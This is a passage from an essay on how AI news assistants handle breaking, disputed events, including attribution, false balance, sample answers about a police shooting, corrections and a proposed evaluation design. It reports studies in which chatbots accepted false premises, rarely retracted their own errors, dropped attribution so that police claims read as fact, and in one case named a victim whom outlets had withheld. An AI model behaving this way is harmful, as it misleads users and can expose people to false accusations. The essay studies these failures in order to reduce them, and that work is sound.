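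Competition between chatbots helps a little, because Suzgun and colleagues found that six chatbots drew on noticeably different sources when answering the same news questions. But users rarely know which sources their own chatbot uses most, so they can't easily correct for that selection.

The opposite worry is that attribution alone treats weak and strong claims alike. "Ukraine says Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha, and Russia says the images were staged" is accurate, but it leaves out the satellite images showing bodies in the street while Russian troops held the town. If assistants always answered this way, a government could make any established fact look unsettled by denying it.

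Once good evidence exists, false balance is a greater danger than the assistant acting as an arbiter. The assistant already makes editorial choices when it selects pages and puts one account before another, and users can contest its judgements more easily when it states them. The worry about acting as an arbiter is still a good reason to keep those judgements narrow. For example, an assistant can reasonably say that a video casts doubt on a police account, but it shouldn't declare that the officer committed a crime.

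A sensible default would be to attribute every disputed claim and say what supports it. The assistant should say which account the evidence favours only if that judgement would still hold if the best piece of evidence were reasonably doubted. If the whole case rests on one unverified video, the answer should go no further than "this casts doubt on the police account".

### How the cost of an error changes the policy

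Suppose that stating a false claim does harm F, and holding back a true one does harm H. If the claim is true with probability p, stating it does an average harm of (1 − p) × F, and holding it back does an average harm of p × H. Stating it is therefore the less harmful choice when:

p > F / (F + H)

For an evacuation order, staying in the path of a fire might be 99 times as bad as leaving unnecessarily. With F = 1 and H = 99, the assistant should pass on the order if it is more than 1% likely to be genuine. For a rumoured name for an attacker, the harms are roughly reversed, and the threshold rises to 99%. Greater harm from delay doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. But these figures, though made up, show why the same evidence can justify leading with one claim and leaving out another.

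The table applies this to six invented cases.

| Case | Mistake to avoid most | First answer | What should change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sheriff orders people out of a valley, and a resident posts that the fire is miles away | Persuading people to stay | Lead with the order | The sheriff lifts it |
| Police say that a man they shot had pointed a gun | Stating a false accusation as fact | Attribute the claim and note the stake | Footage, or what officers found |
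| Two sides in a war blame each other for an explosion at a hospital | Blaming the wrong side | List both accounts | Outside analysis of the crater and fragments |
| Posts online name a man as an attacker | Naming an innocent man | Decline to repeat the name | Police or a court names the suspect |
| A government that jails reporters says that 12 people died when police broke up a protest | Presenting 12 as the full toll | Attribute the figure and call it a likely minimum | Names, graves or hospital records |
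| An electoral commission declares a winner, and the loser alleges fraud | Endorsing a theft, or casting doubt on a fair vote | Report the declaration as fact and attribute the fraud claim | Results from each polling station |

The sheriff decides whether to order an evacuation, so the resident's view of the fire doesn't contradict the order. If the resident reports that the only road out is blocked, the answer should still include that. It should also link to the sheriff's own page, since an impostor could post a false order or a false all-clear.

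For the first hours or days after the hospital explosion, the assistant should attribute each side's account without endorsing either, because both sides have a stake and neither has shown its evidence to anyone independent. The assistant can state as fact that an explosion happened if journalists or footage confirm it. If several outside investigations later agree on the cause, listing only the two sides' denials would be false balance.

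If a user asks whether a man named in rumours is the attacker, the assistant can reply that police have named nobody, without repeating the man's name. If police have ruled him out, the assistant should say so plainly, because that helps him. Models don't reliably follow newsroom customs about naming people. Yezza and colleagues report that ChatGPT named a young victim in a Norwegian trial although most Norwegian outlets had withheld the name.

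The assistant should consider a government's motives when judging its death toll. A government that has just broken up a protest would rather report fewer deaths, so if it reports 12, that is decent evidence that at least 12 people died, but the true number could well be higher. If an exile outlet reports 60 deaths and cites unnamed hospital staff, the answer should also give that figure and its source. If the government had instead blamed the deaths on a foreign air strike, it would have had a reason to exaggerate, and the assistant could no longer treat 12 as a minimum.

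In the election case, the commission's announcement proves that "the commission declared her the winner", but not that "she won the most votes". If the commission publishes results from every polling station and party observers' copies match them, the assistant should say that the evidence supports the result. In July 2024 Venezuela's electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing such results, while the opposition published tally sheets from most of the country's voting machines that showed its own candidate far ahead. An answer that led with the council's figure and mentioned "fraud claims" at the end would have put the weaker evidence first.

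### Sample answers to the shooting

Suppose that police shot the man at 2 pm on a Tuesday and that a user asks, each time, whether he was armed. Some details here go beyond the earlier timeline. At hour 1 the assistant could answer:

> As of 3 pm on Tuesday, only the police have said that he was armed. They say he pointed a gun at officers before one of them shot him. The five news reports I found all rely on the police statement. I haven't found a witness account or video that shows what he was holding. Body-camera footage or an eyewitness account would help settle whether he was armed.

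At hour 3, after the video has appeared:

> As of 5 pm on Tuesday, this is in dispute. Police say he pointed a gun. A bystander's video seems to show a phone in his hand, which casts doubt on the police account. But I can't find anyone who has verified the video, and it shows only one of his hands. Police haven't said whether they found a gun. Their answer, or body-camera footage, would help settle it.

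At hour 6, with witnesses who disagree:

> As of 8 pm on Tuesday, it is unclear. Police say he pointed a gun. One witness says he raised something dark towards the officers, and another says he was talking on his phone. The bystander's video, which a local newspaper has confirmed comes from the scene, seems to show a phone. That makes the police account doubtful, but he could have had a gun that the video doesn't show. Police still haven't said whether they found a gun. Body-camera footage would be the best evidence.

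On day 3, after the police have revised their account:

> As of noon on Thursday, police say he was holding a phone and did not point a gun. This reverses what they said on Tuesday, so earlier reports that he pointed a gun are wrong or out of date. Police say they changed their account after watching body-camera footage, which they haven't released. The bystander's video also seems to show a phone. Police haven't explained their first statement or said whether he had a weapon on him. The footage and the coroner's report should answer much of this.

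The opening sentence of each answer can stand alone, since many people will read no further. The hour 1 answer attributes claims to their sources, because there is nothing to weigh yet. At hour 3, the video justifies a limited judgement. By hour 6, the newspaper's check has removed some of the doubt about the video, so the assistant can make a slightly stronger judgement even though the witnesses' conflicting accounts favour neither side. The day 3 answer leads with the official account, because the police have admitted something that hurts them.

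None of the answers contains a percentage, because the assistant has no measured likelihoods to calculate one from.

### Corrections

The user who got the hour 1 answer may never ask again. A newspaper can correct an article at the same web address, but an assistant's answer stays in one person's chat history or in a screenshot. Stating the time in the first sentence helps a little, because anyone who finds the answer later can see that it is old.

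Models also seem to retract few of their own errors. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, gave three small open models their own wrong answers and let them continue writing. They used only errors that the models could identify when asked separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, although it gave her correct birthplace when asked directly. The best model retracted about a quarter of its wrong answers, and the other two retracted fewer. Further training raised the rate.

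Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often stop to correct their own mistakes, so current assistants may do much better. Breaking news also poses a different problem, because the hour 1 answer was a fair account of what was public, and the assistant has to notice on day 3 that it is out of date. Old articles make this harder. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, found that models often struggle when several versions of a fact appear together, and that organising the information by time improved their answers. An assistant should therefore date each account before comparing them.

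A chatbot may keep more of its users' trust if it corrects its own error than if another source does, which is relevant to companies that may worry about losing trust by admitting errors. In an experiment with 120 people, Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had a friendly chatbot make a false claim about spinach or sleep. Later in the conversation, the chatbot, a web page or an "expert" chatbot corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in it about equally, but people rated the friendly chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 after the expert's correction and 4.76 after the web page's.

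This is encouraging, although a mistake about spinach is much less serious than a false accusation against a dead man. Everyone in the experiment also received the correction within minutes, whereas a news assistant would have to reach people who had left the conversation. A company could offer a button labeled "tell me if this changes" and send a message when the police revise their account. It would have to store the question, so users should have to opt in. When a user returns to the same conversation, the assistant should begin with what has changed since its last answer.

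### Leading questions

Users often include a disputed claim in their question. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots on details from BBC stories that were typically less than a day old. Four leading chatbots correctly answered 88% to 96% of ordinary multiple-choice questions about North American news. When the researchers added a false detail to the question, the same four scored 19% to 70%. One question asked about six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and a tempting wrong answer described the nine people who had died.

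GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed it in 78% of cases but chose the right answer in only 46%. The researchers tested each model on 100 altered questions, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the exact scores matter less than the size of the drop. The results also suggest that noticing a bad premise and finding the truth are partly separate skills. Noticing a bad premise is more useful in breaking news, because the truth may still be unknown.

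If a user asks "Why did he point a gun at the officers?", the answer should therefore begin "Only the police have said that he did". "Why did police murder an unarmed man?" needs a similar correction, because at hour 1 nobody has established that he was unarmed, and "murder" is a legal judgement.

Even a slight hint can shift an answer. When Canadian and Belgian broadcasters asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT told the Canadians it was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told the Belgians it was aimed mainly at the EU. Yezza and colleagues suspect that the assistants tailored their answers to the user's nationality, but the answers could also differ because they came from two different chatbots.

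### Lost attribution

A model can read "police said he pointed a gun" and write "he pointed a gun". In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three small models summarise about 2,000 news articles and used models from the same families to judge the results. On average, the judges flagged 44.9% of the summaries for stating an attributed claim as plain fact. The judges differed greatly in strictness, with a standard deviation of 24.5 percentage points, so the exact rate is very uncertain.

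A larger study seems more reassuring. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries from the AI features of Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet. In the average summary, the source article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted only 2.5%. Most errors came from imprecise wording or added background.

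Both findings can be true, because "he pointed a gun" doesn't contradict an article that attributes the claim to the police. The instructions that Xia and colleagues gave their checking model don't mention dropped attribution, so it may have passed such sentences. They also left sourcing out of their quality scores, reasoning that a summary attributes its claims to the article. But "according to the Herald" doesn't tell readers that the claim came from the police. Perplexity made a similar mistake when it credited Belgium's RTBF with reports that came almost entirely from news agencies.

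The form of the answer matters too. Park and colleagues also asked the models to retell each article as a story from a particular person's viewpoint. The models described the harm without the person who did it in 8.3% of the stories, compared with 1.4% of the summaries. A user who asks an assistant to "tell me the story" of the shooting may be more likely to read that a confrontation turned deadly than that an officer shot a man. Checking each sentence for contradictions would often miss this omission.

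A simple safeguard is to make the model compare its draft with its sources before it answers. It would check that the draft still attributes each disputed claim to whoever first made it. This takes some time, but much less than a new search.

### A test that replays the event

Researchers could test all this by saving the search results for real events at hours 1, 3 and 6 and on day 3, then giving them to a model in order. After each batch, they would ask three versions of the same question: one neutral, one that assumes the police are right, and one that assumes they are lying. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) provides a precedent for the timing. It describes 1,613 pairs, each matching a forecasting question with a news item from around the time when new evidence seemed to emerge.

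To find out whether a model follows rank or evidence, the researchers would also change who makes each claim. Germani and Spitale did something similar in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), where models rated the same text with different authors' nationalities and with no author at all. For the shooting, rank and stake have to vary separately:

| Who says that he pointed a gun | Official? | Has a stake? |
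|---|---|---|
| Police, after their own officer fired | Yes | Yes |
| Police, after a shop's security guard fired | Yes | No |
| The security company, after its guard fired | No | Yes |
| A passing doctor, after the guard fired | No | No |

In every version the source would claim to have watched from the same street corner, and the bystander's video would stay the same. After each answer, the researchers would ask the model separately how likely it thinks the gun claim is. They could then calculate two differences, both for cases where everything else is equal:

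effect of rank = P(gun) when police say it − P(gun) when the doctor says it, after the guard fired

effect of stake = P(gun) when police say it after the guard fired − P(gun) when police say it after their own officer fired

A model that ignores stakes would give the same answer whatever the stakes were. A small effect of rank could be reasonable, because police officers can lose their jobs for making false statements, but a large effect would be hard to defend when the doctor had the same view of the event.

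The researchers should also swap the two sides' claims, so that the police report a phone and the video seems to show a gun. A model that distrusts the police would side with the video in both versions. A model that considers what each source stands to gain or lose would give the police extra weight when they admit that their own officer shot a man holding a phone. Adding four copies of a statement should not change the model's estimate in any version.

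Part of the scoring could use an existing measure. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into single claims and checks each one against every source document. One version of the score is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict, so lower is better. A claim that acknowledges both sides counts as supported by both. On 100 controversial questions, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 51%, and the strongest instruction to write a balanced answer lowered this only to 50%. The same instruction made a Qwen model's score slightly worse.

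Their other version would need a change before researchers used it on breaking news. It divides the number of documents that contradict a claim by the number that either support or contradict it, so lower scores are better. With five copies of the police statement and one report on the video, "he pointed a gun" would score 1/6 and "he was holding a phone" would score 5/6. The model would get a better score by siding with the most copied account. If the researchers first counted the five copies as one document, both claims would score 1/2. "Police say he pointed a gun, but a video seems to show a phone" would score 0.

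People would still have to judge whether each answer was fair, and they have their own biases. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* cites an experiment in which American Democrats and Republicans agreed more with harmless sayings when they believed a politician from their own party had said them. Graders should therefore see different versions of the same event without knowing which one is real.

With 40 events, four times, four sources and three wordings, the basic test would need 1,920 answers per model. Suzgun and colleagues collected 12,600 answers from six chatbots in two weeks, so the size is manageable. Rewriting the saved pages without leaving contradictions would take much more work, and some events don't allow a swap, since only an authority can order an evacuation. Researchers would also need events from after each model's training cutoff, because a model trained on reports of the outcome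 could pass the test from memory.
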